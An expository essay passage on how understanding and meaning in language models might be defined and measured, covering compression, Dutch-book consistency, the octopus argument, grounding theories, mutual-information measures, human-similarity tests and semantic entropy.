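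Suppose the data are a thousand letters that alternate between A and B except for ten errors. Written out in full, they take 1,000 bits, one for each letter. The rule "alternate A and B" might take 50 bits. Identifying one position among a thousand takes about 10 bits, so listing the ten errors takes about 100. The total is about 150 bits, so the rule has compressed the data.

This definition favours EQUATION over LOOK-UP, whatever their scores. LOOK-UP's table is the data written out in full, while EQUATION replaces most of the data with a short formula and keeps only corrections for air resistance. Enlarging the table makes LOOK-UP longer without improving its compression. Block's machine, with its list of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, fails the definition for the same reason.

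Many models give probabilities instead of definite predictions. An outcome to which such a model gave probability *P* takes −log₂ *P* bits to encode. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a near-certain one takes almost none. Training a language model to predict the next piece of text minimises the total number of bits over the training text, so it directly reduces *L*(*D*|*M*). Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of such models, argues that a network can't compress text really well without learning about the reality the text describes. His example is a detective story, where a model has to follow the clues to predict the culprit's name on the last page, because the same guess won't work for every story.

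Queloz and Beckmann test the definition with two ways of compressing Tycho Brahe's astronomical records, which covered two decades of planetary movements. Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws of planetary motion. An imaginary stenographer rewrites them in shorthand, abbreviating recurring terms, until they fit into a much shorter book. Both compressions satisfy the inequality, but the stenographer has learned nothing about the planets, so compressing the records of a subject is not enough to understand it.

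One could reply that the stenographer does at least understand Brahe's notation. Queloz and Beckmann make roughly this argument and extend it to programs that make .zip files, which shrink a file by finding repeated strings and frequent symbols. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues have used a standard file compressor to generate new data. The output was noisy, but it shows that the compressor in effect predicts what comes next. These predictions concern symbols, not the subject of the text. For Queloz and Beckmann, compression always reflects a grasp of some structure, and we need to ask which one.

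That moves the difficulty into the choice of *D*. Shorthand compresses the wording of Brahe's catalogue, but if *D* is the positions of the planets, in any notation, shorthand doesn't help and Kepler's laws shorten the description a great deal. The formula therefore distinguishes Kepler's laws from shorthand only after someone has decided what the data are. A language model's data are text, so a low *L*(*D*|*M*) shows that the model has found patterns in text. Sutskever is probably right that the shortest possible description would have to draw on facts about the world, just as the shortest version of Brahe's book would use Kepler's laws as well as shorthand. But an actual model stops well short of that limit, and its compression so far may have come from facts about the world or from something like shorthand.

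Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose a different definition. A system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and makes it possible to predict and compress data about the domain. They call compression the "shadow" of understanding, which makes it a correlate. The depth of understanding depends on how short the model is, how well it predicts new data and how wide a range of data it covers. To combine brevity with accuracy, they look for the model that minimises

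*L*(*D*_future|*M*) + λ*L*(*M*)

where the number λ says how heavily the length of the model counts. They would let a physicist in search of a unifying law set λ high and an ethnographer set it low. That freedom matters when two models have different strengths. Suppose a vast simulation takes 1,000,000 bits and leaves 100,000 bits of future data unexplained, while a short theory takes 10,000 bits and leaves 500,000. With λ = 1 the theory wins, by 510,000 to 1,100,000. With λ = 0.1 the simulation wins, by 200,000 to 501,000. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could accept this formula and go on disagreeing, since each would choose a different λ.

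The formula does explain why the shortest set of rules isn't always the most illuminating. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" from a single connective, "not both", but "A or B" then becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". *L*(*M*) goes down and *L*(*D*|*M*) goes up, and for everyday reasoning the increase outweighs the decrease.

Some philosophers object that the deepest understanding, such as that of a master craftsman or a wise judge, can't be compressed into principles. Queloz and Beckmann allow a mental model to be tacit, made up of settled habits of perception and inference. This seems a fair answer, although nobody knows how to measure such habits in bits.

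### Understanding as freedom from sure losses

Understanding can also be defined by what a system commits itself to when it makes a claim. Inferential-role semantics holds that the meaning of an expression lies in the inferences it licenses. Anyone who understands "higher than", for instance, accepts that if one mountain is higher than another, the second is not higher than the first. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tests such commitments by betting on them, using the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome.

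The model gives a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, for each of several claims. An imaginary trader may then buy or sell shares in the claims, using the model's credences as prices. A share pays 1 if its claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the trader may use at most one share in total, counting both those bought and those sold. The model's exploitability is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee:

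exploitability = max over *x* of min over *w* of Σ *x*(φ) · (*w*(φ) − *q*(φ))

Here *q*(φ) is the model's credence in the claim φ, and *x*(φ) is the number of shares in φ that the trader buys, which is negative if the trader sells. Each *w* is a logically possible world, and *w*(φ) is 1 if φ is true in that world and 0 if it isn't. The trader chooses the bets, and the minimum over *w* means that only the worst-case profit counts.

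Suppose a model gives a claim a credence of 0.8 in one wording and 0.6 in another. A trader sells half a share at 0.8, receiving 0.40, and buys half a share at 0.6, paying 0.30. If the claim is true, the trader collects 0.50 on one bet and pays 0.50 on the other. If it is false, neither bet pays, so the trader keeps 0.10 in both cases. The smallest change that would make the credences consistent is also 0.10, because moving both to 0.7 shifts each by that amount. These two quantities are always equal, a result Dragonevskiy takes from earlier work.

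A model understands a vocabulary to degree (*k*, ε) if no trader can guarantee a profit above ε by combining at most *k* logically related claims. With *k* = 2, the trader can compare two wordings of a claim, or a claim and its negation. With *k* = 3, the trader can also check whether a model that accepts "A is higher than B" and "B is higher than C" accepts "A is higher than C". The definition makes understanding a matter of degree because checking a large set of claims for complete consistency is NP-complete. Every known method can take exponentially longer as the number of claims grows, so no person or machine with limited resources can be expected to achieve complete consistency.

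Dragonevskiy also proves that a perfect text predictor can be open to a sure loss. In the example, two authors each write half of a body of text. One asserts a claim, the other denies it, and their styles identify them correctly 80% of the time. The best predictor gives the claim a credence of 0.8 when a question comes in the first author's style and 0.2 when it comes in the second's. A trader who sells the predictor half a share in the claim at 0.8 and buys half a share at 0.2 makes 0.30 for certain, and more training data would not change this. Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor is rational to treat style as evidence about who is writing, but argues that a user who happens to choose one phrasing over another has given no evidence about the claim. The same predictor has the lowest *L*(*D*|*M*) that the text allows, so compressing text as well as possible does not protect a system from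 a sure loss.

Dragonevskiy measured exploitability in four language models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Three were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the fourth was SmolLM3-3B. The models answered questions about 600 groups of related claims, some about invented things and some about real places. Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to abandon the project if every model's median exploitability was below 0.05. The medians were between 0.000 and 0.024, which met that condition.

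Later analysis showed that the inconsistency was mostly between question formats. When a trader could bet a Russian yes-or-no question against the same question in an English true-or-false format, the average guaranteed profit was 0.151 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.021 for the 3-billion one and 0.064 for the 7-billion one. The largest model's median exploitability was 0.000 on questions about capital cities but 0.428, out of a possible 0.5, on questions about which of two mountains is higher. Dragonevskiy concludes that this model understands "capital of" but not "higher than".

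That conclusion is doubtful. Someone who doesn't know which of two mountains is higher, and guesses differently when asked twice, lacks knowledge of geography but may still understand "higher than". Dragonevskiy notes that the model is inconsistent on the relations it is uncertain about, which fits this reading. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.000 on the mountains, but a later check found that its credences were close to 0 or 1 on almost everything, so its good score may only reflect high confidence.

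Dragonevskiy then tried to train understanding, in this sense, into the smallest model. Training rewarded correct answers to factual questions and penalised the model by the profit that the best possible trader could make. On claims paired with their negations, the median exploitability fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on the facts alone. But in two of the four training runs, the model became consistent but lost accuracy, and did no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons. Models that collapsed in this way either gave every claim a credence of 0.5 or gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but were unrelated to the facts.

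Adding a penalty for credences far from known truths largely fixed the problem. Eight of ten new runs stayed stable, and median exploitability on negations across the ten was 0.0015. The models answered 84.8% of held-out factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% without the trader. When Dragonevskiy removed the trader but kept the new penalty, exploitability on negations still fell by a factor of about 2.4, but consistency between question formats did not improve. With the same settings, one of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed.

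The collapsed models are counterexamples to the definition. A model that answers 0.5 to everything can't lose to any trader, so by definition it understands every word perfectly. Unlike Block's hypothetical machine, this model occurred in an experiment. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence is not sufficient, since someone who consistently believes the Earth is flat can't lose to the trader either. Dragonevskiy says the definition covers only the inferential part of understanding and leaves out reference to the world.

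### The octopus argument

For Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, the relation to the world is what matters most. They define meaning as a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. (This *M* has nothing to do with the model *M* in the compression formula.) The relation consists of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. To understand is to recover *i* from *e*. Knowing the dictionary meanings of the words is part of this but not all of it. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

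Their argument against language models has three premises. First, communicative intents are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Second, a language model's training data contain expressions but no intents. Third, nobody can work out from expressions alone how they relate to intents. Together, these premises imply that a language model cannot learn meaning.

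Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, and replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in response to similar messages. A accepts the reply, but only because she gives it meaning herself. Then an angry bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. They say that O would fail here, because a useful answer depends on connecting the words to real things.

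In 2019 Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots handle such requests easily. This may be partly because developers also train them on people's judgments of their answers, whereas Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Still, the argument implied that text alone would not get a system very far, and current models learn mostly from text, so the chatbots' success is evidence that at least one of its premises is false. Researchers were already split before that success. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

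In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue against the premise that meaning must reach outside language. They hold that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, that is, its relations to other concepts. "Justice", "prime number" and "quark" are meaningful, although nobody learned them by looking at examples. If this view is right, we can't tell whether a model's states have meaning from the fact that it was trained on text. We would have to look at how those states relate to one another.

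Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that it would be odd to deny language models this kind of meaning. A model that could only manipulate forms would have to memorise its inferences, and most models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text. Søgaard also thinks that text can provide some of what reference provides. Researchers have produced a bilingual dictionary without translated examples by lining up word vectors learned separately from two languages, using only the shape of the two sets. This works because the words of the two languages have similar relations to one another, and Søgaard attributes the similarity to the world that both languages describe.

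A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that all of this still only connects words to other words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made this point in 1990 with the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. The conceptual-role view seems right about words such as "and", whose meaning may be nothing more than the inferences they allow. It is less convincing for "coconut". O could know that coconuts grow on palms, contain milk and are heavier than mangos, and still be unable to pick one out from a pile of fruit. Whether O therefore doesn't know what "coconut" means, or knows the meaning but can't apply it, depends largely on how we use the word "meaning".

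### Recovering meaning from assertions

Bender and Koller's remaining premise, that expressions carry too little information about meaning, lends itself to mathematical study. They applied it to programming languages as well as to English. A model that reads all the Java code on the website GitHub, without seeing any program run, would on their view have no way of learning what the programs do. But programmers write tests into their code, such as

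x = 3; assert x == 3

The second instruction checks that x has the value 3, and programmers rarely write checks that they expect to fail. Someone who reads many such lines could work out what the equals sign in the first instruction does.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a learner could recover from assertions. They write ⟦*e* | κ⟧ for the value of an expression *e* in a context κ, the text on either side of it. The learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, any number of times, and always gets a correct answer. It must then assign each expression a representation. A second program, which cannot make queries, has to judge from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If one learner and one judge succeed for every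 language in some class, then assertions are enough to recover meaning in that class.

They prove that this is possible when every language in the class is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" always has the value 8. To represent an expression *e*, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, say shortest first, and queries whether each one has the same value as *e*. The search always ends, because *e* itself is on the list. The position of the first match becomes the representation. "2+6" and "5+3" both get the position of "8", while "2+7" gets the position of "9", so the judge only has to check whether two positions are the same.

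Most programs are not strongly transparent, because a variable such as x can have different values in different places. Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of languages, based on Python, for which no finite number of questions is enough for a learner to find a representation that is right in every context. Each language has a hidden value *m*, which can be any whole number or infinity, and its programs contain a function that reports whether some number *n* is less than *m*. Suppose the learner has asked about every *n* up to a million and the answer was always yes. *m* could be infinite or 1,000,001. As long as the answer is still yes, asking about larger numbers can't settle whether *m* is finite.

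*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports experiments that fit these theorems. The researchers trained two common kinds of language model on expressions in an artificial logical language, without giving the models the expressions' values. The models could consistently evaluate and compare expressions when the language was strongly transparent. Removing the transparency and changing nothing else substantially reduced their performance.

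The theorems give only limited support to either side of the octopus debate. The negative result concerns exact success in every case, including infinitely many that nobody would ever meet, and a human learner limited to the same questions would fail too. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code but make no strong claims about it. The positive result is of limited help to O because the learner finds out which expressions have equal values, but not what those values are. It can give "2+6" and "5+3" the same number without connecting that number to eight coconuts.

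### Meaning from causal history

Perhaps speakers don't have to connect a word to its referent themselves. People can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano or to the Andromeda galaxy without having been near them, because they belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. Kripke's account of how a word keeps its reference is similar. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extended this idea to language models, which learn from what the community has written. "Coconut" would then refer to coconuts in O's messages because it refers to them in A's and B's.

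A photocopier passes on words that people have used to refer to things, but nobody thinks its internal states are about those things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) try to say what more is needed. They adapt Harnad's problem to language models, which compute with vectors instead of symbols, and ask whether anything inside such a model is about the world independently of how people interpret it. They do not claim that language models understand. The published version (2026) gives two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing through an appropriate causal relation to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

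Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But a representation has to be able to be wrong, and smoke can't be wrong about fire, so Coelho Mollo and Millière add the condition about function. Animals still have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping is failing at it. Similarly, some cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion makes them fire when no edge is there, they misrepresent what is in front of the eyes.

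A language model meets the causal condition indirectly. The world affects people, people write about it, and the model learns from what they write. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most human beliefs about enriched uranium have a similar origin. The selection condition is harder to meet. Training on text alone rewards a model for predicting the next word, and the correct prediction may well complete a false statement. But developers usually then ask people which of two answers is better and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. If the judges prefer true answers, the adjustment favours internal states that carry information about the world. Those states then have the function of tracking the world, even if they sometimes get it wrong. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where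 tracking the position helps a model predict the next move.

Jumbly Grindrod, another philosopher, objected in 2024 that it would be odd if this later training, a relatively marginal procedure, made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Most of what makes the models impressive comes from the earlier training on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning. Simple animals have states that are about things, and a system can produce complex output without having such states.

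A more serious worry is that the judges can only choose answers that seem true to them. If they share a mistaken belief, training will favour states that reproduce the mistake, and one could say that the function of those states is to track the judges' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has, as long as attributing the content helps explain what the system does. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, denies that it helps. Titus proposes that a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its states help cause and explain its behaviour, and argues that statistics about which words occur together explain language models' behaviour better than meanings do, even after ChatGPT's later training.

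The definition also implies that two identical models can differ in whether their words refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. It would answer every question the same way, but they hold that its states would be about nothing, because it has no history. Søgaard considers a less far-fetched case, in which a model is already so good that later training changes none of its weights. Whether a copy's words refer to anything could then depend on whether it went through that training. Søgaard finds this absurd, given how often developers copy, modify and back up models. Training that changes nothing is a hard case for the definition, but ordinary copies are less of a problem than Søgaard suggests, because a backup gets its weights from the original's training and so arguably shares its history.

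Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but maintains that the problem is still unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière also leave part of it open, writing in a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that the best theory of meaning for neural networks may be quite different from the theories philosophers developed for animals. They also take seriously the possibility that language models have states with content that doesn't match any human concept, in which case a model's word "coconut" might be about something other than coconuts.

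### Which definitions can be tested?

Dragonevskiy's definition is the easiest to turn into a test, since it needs only a list of related claims and a way to measure the model's credences. But the first credence measurements were useless because one of the answer options began the same way as the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's answers. A related measure, semantic entropy, is how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning.

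Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can also measure compression by adding up *L*(*D*|*M*) on text the model hasn't seen. To find out whether the savings come from the subject or only from the wording, a researcher can use the same test that would expose the stenographer, and ask for predictions that a grasp of the wording alone wouldn't supply, such as where Venus will be next month.

Bender and Koller's definition gives an exact test for programming languages, since they take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. One can ask a model for a program's output on a given input, then run the program to check the answer. Ordinary conversation has no equivalent check. The speaker can say whether a reply caught what they meant, but that judgment can be wrong. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, speaker A is satisfied with the reply "Cool idea, great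 job!" from an octopus that doesn't understand A's message.

Neither talking to a model nor examining its internal activity could show whether it meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, because the accidental duplicate would be identical in both respects. The evidence would have to come from the developer's training records and from experiments on which internal states the training preserved and why. Developers keep such records, but outsiders usually can't see them.

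## How can meaning be measured in an AI system?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's definition of meaning depends on training records that outsiders seldom see. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a measure that doesn't need them. It relates a variable *X* inside a system, such as a thermostat's temperature signal, to a feature *x* of the world, such as the temperature of the room. *X* is a symbol for *x* in a given set of environments if someone who knows *X* can predict *x* well there.

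Searle denied that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. Armstrong thinks the problem is that the thermostat's signal matches the temperature only in a narrow range of conditions. Similarly, in his view, one side in a dispute about grounding usually describes a situation in which a symbol matches what it refers to, while the other describes one in which it doesn't and concludes that the system never understood. If both sides specify the set of environments at the start, they can test whether the match holds in them.

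### Mutual information

One way to put a number on this, which Armstrong suggests, is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *x*) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x*|*X*)

*H*(*x*) is the uncertainty about *x*, in bits, before *X* is known, and *H*(*x*|*X*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. If something has two possible values with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 1 bit when the two values are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

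Suppose a room is hot half the time and cold half the time, so that *H*(*x*) is 1 bit. A signal agrees with the true temperature 99% of the time, and its errors are equally common in both directions. Seeing the signal leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the signal carries 0.92 bits. A signal that agrees 97% of the time carries 0.81 bits, one that agrees 70% of the time carries only 0.12 bits, and one that agrees 50% of the time carries none.

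A signal that agrees 1% of the time also carries 0.92 bits, because an observer can reverse it. Mutual information therefore measures how much *X* reveals about *x*, but not whether a particular value of *X* stands for "hot" or "cold".

### The thermometer in the sun

In ordinary rooms, a thermostat might be right about the temperature 99% of the time, and a meteorologist who has good instruments and wants to be accurate might be right 97% of the time. The thermostat would then score 0.92 bits and the meteorologist 0.81, so on this evidence the thermostat has the better symbol for temperature.

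In rooms where someone has left the thermometer in the sun or in a fridge, the thermostat can't correct for the error, and its agreement might drop to 70%, or 0.12 bits. The meteorologist can move the thermometer into the shade, allow for the error or find the temperature another way, and so stays near 0.81 bits. Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is better described as measuring the current in the wire from its thermometer. The current matches the temperature in ordinary rooms, but when it doesn't, the thermostat's signal follows the current.

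The result depends on how common the awkward rooms are. If they make up one room in a hundred, the thermostat's overall agreement is 98.7%, which gives 0.90 bits, and it still scores higher than the meteorologist. An average over typical conditions can hide the difference that matters, so it is better to report a separate score for each kind of environment.

Armstrong later switched to the example of detecting a burglar in a greenhouse, because people are not very good at sensing temperature. An alarm on the door fails if the burglar climbs through a window. A heat-sensing camera works in more situations, but someone can spray its lens with infrared-blocking paint, and a bear might set it off. A human guard is harder to fool than either, though a burglar disguised as a table might get past the guard and still show up on the camera. Armstrong argues that no computational system could succeed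 in every possible environment. On this view, grounding depends on how wide a range of environments a symbol works in, and the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though an enormous one.

### Black cats and "gavagai"

If a neural network is trained to sort pictures in which every cat is black and every dog is white, its output carries 1 bit about the animal and 1 bit about the colour. Armstrong argues that asking whether the output means "cat" or "black" has no real meaning within the training pictures, where the two words are in effect synonyms. To separate them, someone has to show the network white cats and black dogs. If all four combinations of animal and colour are equally common and the output follows the colour, it still carries 1 bit about the colour but nothing about the animal.

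The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a harder version of this problem. A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "food", "let's go hunting", "there will be a storm tonight" or "undetached rabbit part". More observation can rule out the storm, because the speaker's internal symbol will predict rabbits better than it predicts weather. But wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so no observation of what the speaker calls "gavagai" can distinguish these two meanings.

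Armstrong treats the two meanings as synonyms, as with the cats, unless they would apply differently in some situation. If the only such situation is bizarre, we also couldn't be sure whether the speaker had meant "rabbit" all along or had extended the word to a new case. He adds that there might be evidence inside the speaker's head. If the speaker has separate internal variables for "part of an animal" and "undetached", a researcher could check whether they become active along with "gavagai". This seems a fair reply for practical purposes, but it goes beyond the original proposal because it depends on how internal variables relate to one another as well as to the world.

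### The problem of error

Theories that base meaning on correlation have trouble explaining mistakes. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a theory of meaning based on information, in which a signal carries the information that something is true only if the signal guarantees it, so the signal can never be wrong. Fodor illustrated the problem with a person whose mental symbol for horses also becomes active when they see a cow on a dark night. The symbol correlates better with "horse, or cow on a dark night" than with "horse", so the theory implies that it means the longer phrase and that the person made no mistake, although we would like to say that they mistook a cow for a horse.

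Dretske's solution was that a symbol gets its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher corrects the learner, so later uses can be wrong. Fodor replied that nothing marks where learning ends, and that a cow seen on a dark night during that period would also have triggered the symbol for "horse". Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition about function is a more recent attempt to allow for error.

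Armstrong's measure has the same problem. The thermostat's signal carries more information about "the room is hot or the thermometer is in the sun" than about the temperature. Armstrong accepts that the thermostat doesn't really measure temperature. But a clever enough trickster can also fool the meteorologist, whose verdict then correlates best with "hot, or made to seem hot by a very good trick", and few people would say that this is what the meteorologist means.

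The measure avoids this result only because an observer chooses *x* first. Once the observer has chosen temperature, every mismatch counts as an error. This lets the observer measure how well *X* follows the temperature, but it doesn't explain why *X* is about temperature, which is what Dretske and Fodor wanted a theory to explain.

### The lazy meteorologist

The next day the meteorologist is off duty and doesn't care how warm the room is. When asked, they give a vague impression that is often wrong. Their symbol now carries little information about the temperature, yet they understand temperature as well as they did the day before. So a symbol can fail Armstrong's test even when the person who has it understands perfectly well.

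He considers two repairs. One is to ask how well the symbol would follow the temperature if the meteorologist wanted it to. The other is to examine the meteorologist's model of temperature, meaning what they know about how it relates to other things. For example, an off-duty meteorologist still knows that a thermometer in the sun reads too high. Under the revised definition, a symbol is grounded if the agent's model of it is reliable enough, across a wide range of environments, for an observer to use that model as evidence about how the real thing behaves.

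Language models may do much better on the revised test. A chatbot without sensors fails the original test completely because it can't tell how warm a room is, but it can explain what sunlight does to a thermometer. The revised test is closer to what people usually mean by understanding. It is also harder to score, because researchers can no longer compute a score from a single pair of variables and have to decide which of the many facts about temperature the model should get right.

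Armstrong set out to replace a philosophical dispute with an empirical test, but he also admits that some judgement remains. Suppose a friend whom the meteorologist respects lies about some effect of heat, and the meteorologist "corrects" a good estimate to a bad one as a result. We could say that the meteorologist didn't fully understand temperature, or that they understood it and trusted the wrong person. Armstrong leaves it to us to decide which mistakes are acceptable. Still, two people who disagree about this case can agree on a list of the conditions in which the meteorologist gets the temperature right, which is more common ground than Searle and his critics had.

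### What text is about

In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), Armstrong imagines an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia is useless until someone finds a key, a short text in both Linear A and English, that lets people read it as a description of the whole world. The key doesn't change the amount of information in the encyclopaedia, in the statistical sense. A key that turned a random string of symbols of the same length into an encyclopaedia would have to contain all the facts itself. Because the Linear A key is short, the facts must already have been in the pattern of the encyclopaedia's symbols.

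Patterns in text can also be evidence for one interpretation over another. Suppose we suspect that "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal" and that "snark" means "fur". If "snark" nearly always accompanies "gavagai", then "rabbit" becomes more likely, since cooked meals don't have fur. This counts against Bender and Koller's premise that expressions alone reveal nothing about what they are used to convey, although the argument relies on a guess about "snark" that the octopus didn't have.

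Armstrong prefers to ask what a system's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts. He suggests that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, may have had symbols grounded as text. Its internal state for "snow" would then track what people write about the weather and predict that words like "cold" will follow. The writing would correspond to the current in the thermostat's wire. To tell whether a model's state tracks the world or what people write about it, a researcher needs cases where the two differ, such as a widespread misconception.

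One of Armstrong's own examples shows how such a measure can mislead. Someone feels fear and disgust together only when they are cold. An observer who doesn't know this might treat the combination as a single symbol for "cold" and find that it predicts the temperature very well. The symbol would then count as very well grounded, even though the person has no such symbol. Anyone searching a neural network for variables that predict something runs the same risk. A high score shows that the observer can use the variable, but not that the network does.

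### Similarity to human concepts

Researchers can compute mutual information only if they can observe *x*, and they can't directly measure an abstract concept like justice. Psychologists have a method that also works for abstract words. They compare how a set of concepts is arranged in a model with how the same set is arranged in people.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used an odd-one-out task in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. A language model gets three objects and picks the one that fits least well, which implies that the other two are more alike. The researchers collected 4.7 million judgements on 1,854 objects, which form about a billion possible triples. They then looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would predict the choices, and needed only 66 numbers per object. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*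 (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images.

Many of the 66 dimensions made sense to people, such as being an animal or having a fine-grained pattern. The models' arrangement of objects aligned strongly with activity in areas of the human brain that respond to particular kinds of things, such as faces or places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

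A score like this needs to be compared with a human standard, because people don't always agree about the odd one out. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the best accuracy to expect at about 68%, given how often people differ, while guessing would give 33%. The representations taken from Meta's LLaMA3-70B scored below 68%. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that testing a subset of the 1,854 concepts gave nearly the same results as testing the full set, which made it practical to test 77 models with 35,000 judgements each.

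Language models' ratings of words resemble people's more closely on some scales than on others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models and two Google models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as pleasantness and concreteness, had no direct connection with the senses. Six measured how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with a particular part of the body. Existing ratings from thousands of people let the researchers check whether a model resembled a person less than people resemble one another.

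On the seven non-sensory scales, they found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons between a model and people. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions, and all six involved GPT-4. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, and its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision explained about 70% of the variation in that advantage, but the corresponding figure for Google's two models was only 26%. The models in each pair also differed in ways the companies haven't disclosed, so training on images may not explain the whole advantage.

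An earlier result looks more favourable to learning from text. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar the two sensations in each pair are. The models' answers correlated significantly with people's on all six datasets and reproduced the colour wheel, in which violet leads back to red. The two studies tested different abilities, and a model can learn from text that orange is closer to red than to blue but still misjudge how much people rely on smell when they think of a flower.

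It is doubtful that either kind of score measures meaning. Xu and colleagues, for instance, asked a model how exciting "human beings think each word is", so a good answer shows that the model knows how people rate words. They cite studies in which people born blind represent colours much as sighted people do. If the blind people's ratings had turned out differently, we still wouldn't conclude that "red" was meaningless when they said it. Because the method uses the average person as the standard, it also guarantees a low score for any mind that categorises the world in its own way, such as Block's Martians.

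Developers can also train for the score directly. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of words. They computed how far apart each pair of words was in the model's ratings and in people's, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724, although the model had gained no experience of smell or touch.

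Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.577, which suggests that the model did more than memorise. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the score for bodily actions also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345. But training in a question-and-answer format brought much smaller gains when the researchers asked for ratings. A better grasp of smell should have shown up in either format, so part of the improvement probably came from learning how people fill in a rating scale.

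*Symbols and grounding in large language models* defends this line of research by arguing that there is little reason to say grounding matters if nobody can measure a difference between concepts learned with the senses and concepts learned without them. This argument is reasonable if the question is which system is a better model of the human mind. It is weaker against Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think a system's history matters too.

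### Semantic entropy

Another measure, semantic entropy, compares the meanings of a model's answers to the same question. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to detect hallucinations, fluent statements that a model has made up, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a fuller version in 2024. It assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer will give different ones when asked repeatedly. It compares meanings rather than wordings because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure in three steps.

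1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words.
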